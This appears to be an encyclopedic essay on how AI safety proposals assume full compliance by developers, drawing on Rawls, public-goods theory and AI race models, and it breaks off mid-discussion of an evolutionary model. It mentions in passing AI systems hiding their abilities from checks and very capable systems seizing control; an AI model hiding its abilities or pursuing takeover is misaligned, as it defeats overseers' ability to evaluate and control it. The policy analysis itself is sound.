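# Alignment and AI safety proposals under partial compliance by developers

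## Full compliance, partial compliance and AI developers

Proposals for making advanced artificial intelligence safe usually say what developers should do, such as test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it or stop training once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Many of these plans work as described only if every company able to build such systems follows them. Political philosophers call this assumption full compliance, meaning that everyone to whom a rule or plan applies does what it requires. They contrast it with partial compliance, in which some do only part of what is required, or none of it. The distinction comes from a theory of justice and is older than the AI industry.

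### Rawls and strict compliance

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) looked for principles to govern a society's main institutions, such as its constitution and economy. He confined most of the book to a society in which everyone acts justly and helps to uphold just institutions. He called the study of that society strict compliance theory, though later writers mostly say "full" instead of "strict". Partial compliance theory deals with injustice. Rawls included in it punishment, just war, civil disobedience, revolution and compensation for past wrongs, hardly any of which would arise if everyone acted justly.

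Rawls defined ideal theory by two conditions, full compliance and favourable circumstances. Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, explains the second as a society having developed far enough, economically and socially, to realise justice. Either condition can fail without the other, so Rawls divided non-ideal theory into one part that deals with natural limits and historical accidents and another that deals with wrongdoing. Restricting children's freedom belongs to the first part because it is not a response to anyone's injustice, while restraining violent religious sects belongs to the second because it responds to what the sects do. AI safety has both kinds of problem. If nobody yet knows how to check whether a model is hiding its abilities, circumstances are unfavourable, and even perfect goodwill among the companies would not provide a check. Compliance fails when a reliable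 check exists and one company skips it to save a month.

Rawls wrote that people face the problems of partial compliance in everyday life, but he postponed them because he believed that ideal theory provides "the only basis for the systematic grasp of these more pressing problems". On this view, we need a picture of a just society to tell how far an existing one departs from it and which departure to repair first. Rawls also acknowledged that his principles may not hold under unjust conditions, because the imagined parties who choose them do not have such conditions in mind. Philosophers still dispute whether ideal theory is a good place to start.

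Rawls asked under what conditions people with ordinary human capacities could sustain full compliance, a question that would make no sense if he had taken compliance as given. Political philosophers nonetheless commonly describe him as simply assuming it, as Kugelberg and Stemplowska point out in *Partial Compliance Theory*. A safety plan can likewise explain why each company would find it worthwhile to comply, or it can assume compliance and say only what developers should do.

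### Three meanings of "ideal"

Critics who call a theory "ideal" may be making different complaints, and Valentini distinguishes three that philosophers had conflated. In the first sense, a theory is ideal if it assumes full compliance. In the second, it is ideal if it is utopian, meaning that its author sets aside some or all of the limits on what people and institutions can feasibly do. In the third, it is ideal if it describes a good society as an end state and leaves out the steps for getting there. Partial compliance by AI developers concerns the first sense.

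The senses overlap. Political realists, whom Valentini discusses under the second heading, count full compliance among the over-optimistic assumptions that they want philosophers to drop. But a plan can be realistic in every other respect and still need every company to comply. A proposal to send inspectors to every large data centre could be fully costed, include transitional steps and use only equipment already on sale, but it would still leave some data centres uninspected if one country turned the inspectors away. Conversely, a plan for one company to build a system that provably never deceives its users may be hopelessly utopian but require nothing of anyone else.

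### When others do not do their part

A rule that suits full compliance may give no guidance once somebody breaks it. *Why Strict Compliance?* (May, 2021) gives the example of Anne and Bruno, who are in the quiet car of a train, where passengers must not make phone calls and may speak only briefly, in a low voice, for a pressing reason. Anne makes a long call, and when Bruno whispers a request to stop, she carries on. The rule does not settle what Bruno may do next. Presumably he may not throw her phone out of the window, but he does not necessarily have to endure the noise. The passengers need further rules for when one of them ignores the original rule.

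May defends Rawls's order of work, arguing that people who cooperate have to settle the terms for compliers before they can settle the response to violators. But he accepts that arguments for tax codes, highway speed limits and workplace safety regulations should not presume that everyone will comply. Most AI safety proposals are similar, because they aim to prevent harm, and whether they succeed depends on what happens when some developers ignore them.

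Some rules explicitly apply only when enough other people comply. Valentini's *The Case for Ideal Theory* gives the example of a duty to obey the law if most of one's fellow citizens obey it. Where very few do, the rule gives no guidance. An author who writes "developers should" may be relying on a similar unstated condition.

Valentini goes through three answers, distinguished by the philosopher David Miller, to the question of what compliers should do. They could do more than their fair share, exactly their fair share, or less. Sandra, a rich woman in an unjust society, gives away the amount that would end poverty if everyone else did their share. Others don't, and many would think she ought to give more, since she could help many more people at little cost to herself. Hugh spends five hours a week campaigning for reform. His five hours may be enough, because the movement is short of campaigners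 and extra hours from him would add little. Jason could join a protest that would keep an activist out of prison if enough people turned up. Nobody else is going, and if he protested alone he would face hostility without helping the activist.

Valentini doubts that any single principle covers all of these cases. They differ in how much one person's contribution achieves without the others'. Safety measures differ in the same way. A developer that publishes a method for catching dangerous behaviour is in something like Sandra's position, since others can benefit from the method whatever the rest of the industry does. A developer that stops training while its rivals continue may be in Jason's position.

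Kugelberg and Stemplowska add that a theorist can assume noncompliance only by others, or also by the people the theory addresses. Just war theory, for example, sets requirements for a state under attack and expects that state to follow them, whatever the attacker does. Economists who study government often expect lapses from every official and look for incentives that will produce good results anyway. A careful AI company deciding whether to act alone is asking what compliers should do when others may not comply. A legislature writing rules for the whole industry should expect lapses from everyone, including the companies that helped draft the rules.

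### Compliance by degrees

Compliance is seldom all or nothing. Kugelberg and Stemplowska distinguish cases by how many people fall short, how important the violated requirements are, and why people violate them. They also note that "noncompliance" can mean either wrongdoing alone or any conduct below the standard, even if it is innocent. The broad meaning is more useful for questions about AI risk, because a start-up that has never heard of a safeguard and a large company that has studied and rejected it both release models without it.

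If 80% of developers adopt a measure, the world may not get 80% of the benefit. *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance* (Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) examines whether benefits are proportional to compliance for fairness in hiring software. It simulates a job market with 50 employers and 1,250 new applicants in every round, some of them from a disadvantaged group with lower average scores. Ordinary employers hire the ten highest scorers who apply. Compliant employers hire from each group in proportion to its share among either their own applicants or all applicants in the market.

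When k% of employers complied, progress towards the results of full compliance could fall far short of k%. The shortfall was worse when compliant employers matched the whole market. As an illustration for regulators, Dai and colleagues suggest that if 20% of the population held out, half of the possible benefit might be lost. When applicants could choose where to apply in light of employers' policies, partial compliance could also sort the two groups into different workplaces. The model is deliberately crude, and its numbers do not carry over to AI safety, but there too the number of developers who comply is a poor substitute for an estimate of the benefit.

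### Who the developers are

An AI safety proposal, broadly defined, is a plan to lower the chance that AI systems cause serious harm. It may concern how a company trains a model, how it guards against misuse, when it releases the model, or whether it builds the model at all. An alignment proposal is a narrower kind of plan that aims to bring an AI system's behaviour or goals into line with some standard.

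People disagree about which standard AI developers should comply with. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes three ideals. Task reliability means that a system does what its developer intends. Social judiciousness means that systems in real use meet some external moral or social standard. Takeover avoidance means that very capable future systems do not pursue goals that would lead them to seize control. Who is harmed by one company's failure depends on which ideal it fails to meet. An unreliable coding assistant mainly affects its users, while a takeover would also affect people who had never heard of the company.

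Most of these proposals concern the "frontier", the most capable end of the field, whose boundary moves. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what models can do, with no fixed threshold for model size or training compute. Under such a definition, a proposal can come to apply to more developers without being rewritten.

In late 2026, a few American companies lead AI development, above all Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers are close behind, and several of them release open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and run or modify the model. The developer cannot recall the copies, and users can try to remove the safeguards.

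The best-known recent case is Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot. When it appeared, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported analysts' view that it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that K3 and another open model, GLM 5.3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had built Anthropic's business. *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

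Developers outside China also release open-weight models. Amazon has one called Ergo, and Mistral, the leading French developer, has recommitted to open weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) connects Mistral's decision with France's wish for sovereignty in AI. The same paper describes safety standards across the industry as uneven. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites work on models from other countries, including EXAONE 4.0 from South Korea and Apertus from Switzerland. A plan for "developers" may therefore have to suit firms and public institutions with very different budgets, governments and reasons for building models.

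### Defectors, followers and partial adopters

The number of developers matters partly because much AI risk extends beyond each developer's own customers. A person who wants help with a cyberattack can turn to whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, and the victim need not be a customer of the company that made it. Similarly, if nine tenants in a block of flats lock the shared street door at night and the tenth leaves it open, a burglar can rob any of them. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that skips an expensive or slow precaution can undercut or outpace those that take it.

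A *defector* is a developer that could adopt a measure but does not, or that adopts it and later drops it. In the block of flats, the defector is the tenant who has a key but props the door open for friends who are coming late.

A *follower* is a developer that reaches a given capability later than the leaders. A follower may adopt every safeguard, and may even turn out to be the most careful developer, but an agreement the leaders made among themselves earlier does not bind it.

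A *partial adopter* uses a weaker version of a measure or applies it to only some of its models, like a tenant who locks the door on weekdays but leaves it open at weekends.

One company can be a follower and a defector at once. Partial adoption may be the form of partial compliance that is hardest to see from outside. In 2025, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous capabilities of their models to the safeguards they will use. But Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in its *Second key update*, cautions that implementation can be mixed and that outsiders have difficulty verifying the commitments. A *compliance pattern* is a full description of who adopts a measure, how fully and how soon, and full compliance is one of many possible patterns.

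Which pattern occurs depends partly on the *alignment tax*, which is what a developer gives up in speed, money or performance by using a safety measure. For example, the measure may delay products, require extra staff or result in a model that does less. How much of this tax a leading company can bear depends on its *lead time*, which is how long the next developer takes to match the leader's capability.

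Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind proprietary models, whose developers don't release the weights. Suppose a leading developer has a single pursuer, 93 days behind, which skips a safety measure the leader adopts. If the measure delays the leader by 60 days, it would still be 33 days ahead, but a 120-day delay would put it 27 days behind. The 93-day figure may overstate the lead, since the nearest rival could be another proprietary developer only a few weeks behind.

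## How to find the assumption in a safety proposal

Authors seldom write that their plan needs every developer to comply, so the reader usually has to work it out. Four steps are enough:

1. Rewrite the proposal as "if these developers do X, then risk Y stays low".
2. Name the developers it needs.
3. Remove one of them and ask whether the conclusion still follows.
4. Classify the assumption that this developer would comply. The author may argue for it, state it, leave it unstated, or propose to bring it about through enforcement.

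### The steps applied to a recent proposal

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Faisal reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026) that the frontier labs would agree on the limits and prove that their safeguards work before crossing each one. As a conditional, the proposal is "if every frontier lab keeps its AI within the shared limits, people will remain in control".

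The "then" half needs as much care as the "if" half because it determines which developers must comply. A company can keep a promise that its own models will not help anyone make a biological weapon without relying on other developers, but a promise that nobody will make such a weapon with any AI's help depends on every developer of a capable model. If the author made only the narrower claim, that is the one to audit.

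The second step requires replacing "frontier lab" with a list of names. In late 2026 the list would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and probably some of their Chinese rivals. It also needs to allow for companies that catch up later, because a company that reaches one of the limits in 2028 matters to the plan even if it is still little known.

The third step removes the developer most likely to refuse. Altman and Brockman argue that humans might be unable to control an AI vastly beyond their understanding, even if its makers had aligned it perfectly. By that reasoning, a single lab that ignored the limits could cause the loss of control that the limits are meant to prevent, so the conclusion no longer follows. Other plans weaken gradually. If ten labs agree to search widely used software for security flaws and one drops out, the other nine still find flaws. Repeating the step with a partial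 adopter and a follower is useful, since a plan that survives one kind of shortfall may not survive another.

In the fourth step, Altman and Brockman only state their assumption. They call their position "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make", which shows whom they are counting on but gives no reason to expect those labs to agree. An author who showed that a safeguard saved its users money would be arguing for compliance. The proposal would include enforcement if it let a regulator halt any training run that passed a limit.

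The assumption also appears in research papers. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) say that governing how companies develop AI requires buy-in from most or all of the leading developers. Whether it is "most" or "all" changes the result of the third step, because a plan that needs most developers can still work if one drops out, while a plan that needs all of them fails.

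### Signs in the text

Certain habits of wording suggest that an author has assumed full compliance. They are reasons to run the test, but a proposal may show several and still pass.

One sign of the assumption is a recommendation addressed to nobody. The heads of three top AI companies agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", as AISafety.info notes in *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), but that statement assigns no task to any particular person or company. The word "we" can hide the same gap because its meaning shifts. In Altman's *Our principles* (2026), a statement of how OpenAI intends to operate, "we" usually means the company, but in "we need a society-wide approach" to engineered pathogens, it means more or less everyone. Replacing each "we" with a name makes the difference clear.

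Another is a per-model risk used to support a claim about the world. As of May 2025, Anthropic's safety policy, since revised, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels. This works as a claim about Anthropic's models, but AISafety.info introduces the policy, along with those of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as the companies' plan for reducing the risk of extinction, which also depends on everyone else's models. Suppose ten developers each keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe from their own models to 1%, and the chances are independent. Each could truthfully report a 1% risk, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in the year would be nearly 10%.

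A plan may also make no provision for developers who don't adopt it. In *Our principles*, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most work better than people can.) *Our principles* does not cover what OpenAI would do if one of those projects declined to collaborate and carried on.

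Finally, an author may count a technique as a success once it exists, whether or not anyone uses it. Anwar and colleagues describe obstacles to developing "technical affordances" that may help to assure safety, and pose more than 200 research questions. A good answer to one of the technical questions would be a method that a developer could still ignore. They avoid this mistake by treating governance as a separate challenge, but a reader who took the technical chapters alone as a safety plan would make it. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI commits separately to doing safety research and to "driving the broad adoption of such research".

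### A worked example: OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The Charter also contains one of the industry's best-known promises, that OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI wrote that it was worried about the last stage of AGI development becoming a race without time for adequate precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

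Written as a conditional, the clause becomes "if OpenAI stops competing with a careful project that is close to AGI, and helps it, there will be time for adequate precautions". The clause mentions only OpenAI and that project, but the conclusion also depends on what every other developer near the frontier does.

OpenAI's promise depends heavily on the leading company. The leader has to actually be careful, and OpenAI has to recognise that it is, although the two companies may have spent years criticising each other's safety work. The leader also has to reveal enough about its progress for OpenAI to judge whether success within two years is likelier than not. Then it has to accept OpenAI's help and use the relief from competition to take precautions. If it used OpenAI's staff and computers to finish sooner, it would satisfy the wording of the promise but defeat its purpose. If the leader is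 careless, the promise does not apply, and OpenAI remains free to race when a race is most dangerous.

Third developers matter just as much. Suppose that OpenAI is two months behind the leader and another company is three months behind. If OpenAI stops, the leader's margin over its nearest competitor grows from two months to three. If the other company were a year behind, the margin would grow by ten months. OpenAI's withdrawal might even help the third company, which could hire researchers who did not want to work for the leader, or gain OpenAI's customers. The conclusion therefore fails if a third developer keeps racing, unless that developer is far behind, and in 2026 several developers are close together.

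The clause may also need a government's cooperation. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers have sued under American antitrust law, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to slow AI down. The plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver. An agreement between OpenAI and a rival to stop competing could lead to a similar suit, even if the companies had good motives.

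So the clause rests on several assumptions. OpenAI states the assumption that the leading developer is careful, because it makes care a condition of its help. It does not state its assumption about third developers. *Planning for AGI and beyond* offers something of an argument that OpenAI itself will comply. It presents the clause, together with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure that aligns the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

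Altman left the promise out of *Our principles* in April 2026, which raises the question of whether it still stands. The Charter, which contains the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in late June. OpenAI had also agreed to keep the Charter as part of the restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the new corporation must publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out that mission. Desmarais (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding, in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, that OpenAI "will no longer step aside".

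But an obligation to publish a promise is weaker than an obligation to keep it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign critical of the change, welcomes the clause's survival as an important concession, but points out that it doesn't legally bind the corporation because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation. The memorandum requires OpenAI's nonprofit parent to give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the corporation's mission, but amending the Charter requires no such notice. The Charter's wording also lets OpenAI decide which projects are careful enough and when they are close enough.

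OpenAI's recent behaviour does not suggest that it is looking for a reason to step aside for a rival. In October 2026 Altman told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Huxiu's Chinese summary of that report, *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), lists them as an international inspectorate, a merger of the main labs, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop the rest. Altman preferred the inspectorate and opposed the single company. He also told staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive edge while it waited for everyone to coordinate. Strictly, that is compatible with the Charter, because the commitment to step aside applies when a careful rival is close to success, which is different from waiting for general agreement. Still, a company that thinks it must not fall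 behind has a strong motive to decide that no rival qualifies.

### Two ways to get the audit wrong

The third step can make a proposal look worse than it is. One example is the inspectorate, which Huxiu compares to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities. Developers could continue their research, but they would have to accept inspections and safety restrictions once a model reached a certain level of capability. If one developer is removed, the plan no longer covers everyone. An auditor who stopped there would report that the proposal assumes full compliance, even though the inspectorate is meant to secure it.

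A proposal of this kind calls for different questions. Could inspectors find a training run that a company wanted to hide? What would happen to the company if they found it? Who would act if the company's government refused to admit the inspectors? The same questions apply to a treaty. If the proposal answers none of them and includes only a claim that a regulator "will ensure" compliance, it has assumed its enforcement, and the original criticism still applies.

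The opposite mistake is to assume that a proposal deals with partial compliance because it mentions other developers. One way to check is to delete the mention and see whether any recommendation or conclusion changes. In *Our principles*, Altman writes, "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone." His proposal for engineered pathogens fits that remark, because countermeasures that work against any pathogen would help no matter which company's model the attacker had used. For alignment, he proposes that OpenAI make its own systems safe and collaborate with others when necessary. That advice would be the same without the remark, and it does not reduce the danger from another company's misaligned system.

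In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, quoted by AISafety.info, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company had considered that rivals might not comply, and said that it might not comply either. Deleting that sentence would change the conclusion a good deal, because it would turn a conditional commitment into a firm one.

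## How to calculate the effect of developers who do not comply

Removing a developer can show that a proposal's conclusion no longer follows, but not how much worse the outcome would be. That depends on how the developers' efforts combine. One careless company might undo everyone else's work or make hardly any difference.

### Four ways safety can add up

Economists study this question in the theory of public goods, such as clean air, which benefit everyone, including people who did nothing to provide them. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each person contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that contributions can also combine in other ways, and that how they combine affects how far people fall short of the ideal amount.

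Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the possibilities with city walls. If the strength of a single wall depends on the total work of its builders, the city's defence is an *additive* good. If attackers will climb over the wall at its lowest point, defence is a *weakest-link* good, and extra height elsewhere is wasted. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, defence is a *best-shot* good. Other goods have a *threshold*, so contributions achieve little until they reach a certain total, as with a bridge that is useless until it spans the river.

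The economist Scott Barrett sorted global problems in a similar way in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, and Anomaly (2009) gives some of his examples in a review of it. One country could protect all the others from an asteroid by building a missile system to divert it. Eradicating polio requires every country to take part. Slowing climate change requires most of the large emitters to take part, but it could succeed without a small country such as Monaco.

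The AI catastrophes that researchers worry about most, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI, are close to weakest-link problems, in which one careless developer can endanger everyone. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues compare unsafe AI development to an infectious disease, which starts in one place and crosses borders.

Discoveries are best-shot goods. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. One team's breakthrough would give everyone the method. But if any careless developer can cause a catastrophe, everyone also has to use the method, so its use is a weakest-link good. Much technical alignment research is likewise a best-shot good to discover and a weakest-link good to use.

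Everyday harms tend to be additive. If chatbots give bad medical advice and a company with a tenth of the users fixes the fault, about a tenth of the harm disappears. Defence against a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, has a threshold. Once enough machines have the patch, the worm reaches too few new machines to keep spreading. AI companies that help patch software might therefore have little effect on worms until they have helped patch most of it.

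Hirshleifer found that people fall short of the ideal amount by less for weakest-link goods than for additive goods, and by more for best-shot goods. Anyone who slackens in a weakest-link case directly lowers their own protection, but in a best-shot case they can wait for somebody else to do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed these predictions.

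That is mildly encouraging for AI, but Varian's model is less encouraging. In a weakest-link system, nobody gains by taking more care than the least careful participant, so the participant who benefits least from safety relative to its cost sets the level for everyone. If costs differ between participants, the system also tends to become less reliable as more join, because each newcomer might have a higher cost of care than anyone before. New AI companies could therefore lower the general level of safety even if they were, on average, as careful as the existing ones.

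Thresholds can make cooperation easy or nearly impossible. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) discusses an experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which six players received €40 each. Over ten rounds, without talking to one another, each could pay €0, €2 or €4 a round into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept what they had left. Otherwise, each had a 90% chance of losing it. If all six paid €2 every round, each would keep €20, compared with an average of €4 if nobody paid. Even so, only five of the ten groups reached the target.

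Barrett thinks the groups failed mainly because the players could not talk. He calculates that if they could have signed a treaty, a player who stayed out would have ended up with €4, compared with €20 for signing. The other five would have done best to contribute €84 between them and leave the holdout to pay the remaining €36.

Countries can coordinate to avoid a catastrophe when they all know the threshold that triggers it. When they don't, Barrett finds, coordination normally collapses, because each country can contribute a little less effort and raise the chance of disaster only slightly. *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (2016) identifies circumstances in which rational players guarantee a catastrophe that all of them want to avoid. Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before people lose control of it, so a developer considering one more step can always tell itself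 that the step is probably safe. The comparison is loose, since a single AI developer might cross such a threshold alone, whereas Barrett's threshold concerns the total effort of many countries.

### When any developer can cause the disaster

Suppose that each developer has some chance, *p*, of causing a catastrophe over a given period, and that these chances are independent. The world escapes only if every developer avoids causing one, so:

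total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

As an illustration with invented numbers, take five developers and a safety measure that cuts a developer's risk from 20% to 1%.

| Compliance pattern | Total risk |
|---|---|
| All five comply | 4.9% |
| Four comply, one defects | 23.2% |
| Three comply, two defect | 37.9% |
| Two comply, three defect | 49.8% |
| One complies, four defect | 59.4% |
| None complies | 67.2% |
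| All five comply partly, at 5% each | 22.6% |

One defector makes the total risk nearly five times as high as under full compliance. If the other four developers eliminated their own risk entirely, the total would still be 20%, whereas persuading the defector to halve its risk would bring the total down to 13.5%. Once the careful developers have agreed to a plan, its advocates would therefore do better to focus on the defector.

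The benefit of complying also depends on how many other developers comply. The first developer to comply lowers the total risk of catastrophe by 7.8 percentage points and the fifth lowers it by 18.3, because preventing one developer from causing a catastrophe matters more when the others are unlikely to cause one. Unlike Jason, the protester who would achieve nothing alone, the first developer reduces the risk even if no others comply. A measure can therefore have disappointing results while only one or two companies use it and still be well worth extending to the rest.

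Counting the developers that adopt a measure can underestimate the remaining risk. If all five developers adopt a weaker version that leaves each with a 5% risk, the total risk is about the same as if four complied fully and one ignored the measure, but the count would show full adoption.

That last comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the developers' risks are independent. The blog post *Marginal Risk Is BS* points out that developers use similar technology, so if one company's AI turns out to be dangerous, the others' probably will too. At one extreme, the risks overlap completely and the total equals the largest individual risk, which is 20% with either one defector or five, but only 5% with universal partial adoption. At the other extreme, no two developers would ever cause a catastrophe in the same period, so the risks add up to 24% with one defector and 25% with universal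 partial adoption.

The estimate for a single defector therefore varies only from 20% to 24% depending on how the developers' risks are related, while the estimate for partial adoption varies from 5% to 25%. An auditor comparing the two should ask whether the developers are likely to fail for the same reason. The partial adoption estimate would be closer to 5% if the main risk is a flaw in a training method they all use, and closer to 25% if it is separate lapses in security.

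The number of developers is a poor guide to how much risk each one adds. *Marginal Risk Is BS* reasoned that, with between three and ten frontier developers, each would naively account for between a third and a tenth of the total. A commenter gave a counterexample with three developers, each 80% likely to build an AI that could kill everyone. The first to build one would have a 10% chance of having aligned it well enough, and that would determine whether everyone survived. The total risk is 89.3%, but with two developers it would still be 86.4%, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The post's author accepted that the original reasoning was too simple.

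### When the first to arrive decides the outcome

In the commenter's example, unlike the five-developer case, only the first developer's AI matters. That could happen if the first sufficiently powerful system prevented others from doing harm, or did so much harm itself that the others made no difference. The calculation therefore weights each developer's risk by its chance of building such a system first.

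In another example with invented numbers, developers A and B are equally likely to be first. A's AI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and B's a 30% risk, so the total risk is 20%. A then adopts a precaution that cuts its risk to 1%. If A loses no speed, the total falls to 15.5%. But if the delay lowers A's chance of being first from 50% to 10%, the total rises to 27.1%, because B's riskier system will probably arrive first. The total stays at 20% if A's chance of being first drops to about 34%.

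In general, let *q* be A's original chance of being first, *a* its original risk and *b* the risk from B. Let *q′* and *a′* be A's chance and risk after it adopts the precaution. Caution lowers the total risk only if:

q′ × (b − a′) > q × (b − a)

Each side is how much safer A is than B, multiplied by the chance that A is first. In the example, A was 20 points safer than B and had a 50% chance of being first, so the product was 10 points. With the precaution, A is 29 points safer than B, so it needs at least a 10/29 chance of being first, or about 34%, to do as well.

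Caution is most likely to backfire for a company that is already careful. If A had started out at 30%, the same as B, the right-hand side would be zero and any reduction in A's risk would help, however slow A became. At worst, B would arrive first with the risk that A used to have. But if A had already cut its risk to 2%, a further precaution that halved it to 1% would help only if it lowered A's 50% chance of arriving first by less than two percentage points. Large reductions in risk that barely slow a careless developer are therefore very likely to help, while small reductions that greatly slow the most careful developer may not.

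With more than one rival, *b* is the average risk of the developers who gain the chances that A loses. If A's nearest competitor is equally careful, A can slow down a lot without doing much harm. A also does less harm if its lead is longer than the delay, so the actual lead times of AI developers matter a great deal.

An auditor should identify the kind of danger a proposal addresses before calculating the effect of non-compliance. If any developer can cause the disaster, a precaution that slows one company still lowers the total risk, provided that the others carry on as before. If the first developer to reach advanced AI determines the outcome, the same precaution could raise the risk. Many real dangers probably fall between these two cases.

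### When rivals respond

Both calculations treat each developer's risk as fixed, apart from the effect of the precaution. In practice, a company may cut corners because it fears losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level.

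A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. How much that victory is worth to a losing team depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.6, its rival can win only by cutting its own safety to below 0.3. The rival's AI would then have less than a 30% chance of avoiding disaster, so winning would be worth less than 0.3 to the rival. Letting the leader win gives the rival a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, for an expected value of 0.3. So the rival lets the leader win, and the risk of disaster is 40%. If the leader chose a safety above 0.6, the rival would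 do better by overtaking.

More generally, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity in the example rises to 1, the leader's safety is only 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If the teams are level and there is any enmity, neither takes any care and disaster is certain.

We can use the same assumptions to calculate what happens when the leader takes full precautions regardless of its rival. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the rival can now win with a safety of just under 0.7, which it prefers to losing. The risk falls from 40% to just over 30%, even though the less capable team wins, because that team no longer has to reduce safety as much to win. With a lead of 0.4, however, full precautions increase the risk. Under competition, the leader would have chosen a safety of 0.8, for a risk of 20%, but when it takes full precautions, the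 rival wins with a risk of just over 40%. Even in this simple model, unilateral caution can reduce or increase the risk, depending on how close the race is.

*Racing to the Precipice* also reports that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, information can increase it too, because teams that know how capable they and their rivals are may take less care than teams that do not.

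The result about information depends on the extreme assumption that the slightest lead in performance guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops this assumption. In its model, better performance only makes victory more likely, to a degree that depends on how "decisive" the race is. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a team a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is set at 5, and more than 99% when it is set at 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to raise a team's chance of winning.

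Emery-Xu and colleagues found that information about rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects. Competitors who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close take more risks. The second effect is stronger only when the race is highly decisive. When luck matters more, teams are often safer if they know their rivals' capabilities than if they know only their own. A proposal that would have AI companies disclose their models' capabilities therefore relies on an assumption about how much a small lead is worth.

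Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that, in their model, a race is more dangerous when a loser's AI can contribute to a disaster. Losers tend to be less capable teams, which cut more corners, and each team has a reason to leave safety to the others.

A long lead does not always make a race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding whether to deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state refrains from using the risky technology unless it catches up. Between bitter enemies, however, a larger gap can increase the risk of disaster. A plan that relies on a leading company's head start should therefore account for how the companies behind it will react.

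Evolutionary race models assume that developers imitate whichever strategy seems to be succeeding, rather than working out the best reply to their rivals. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach. In its model, some developers always take safety precautions, which cost money and limit them to a speed of 1, while others skip the precautions and move at a higher speed, *s*. The first developer to finish wins a large prize, but an unsafe winner has a probability *p* of suffering a disaster and losing everything.

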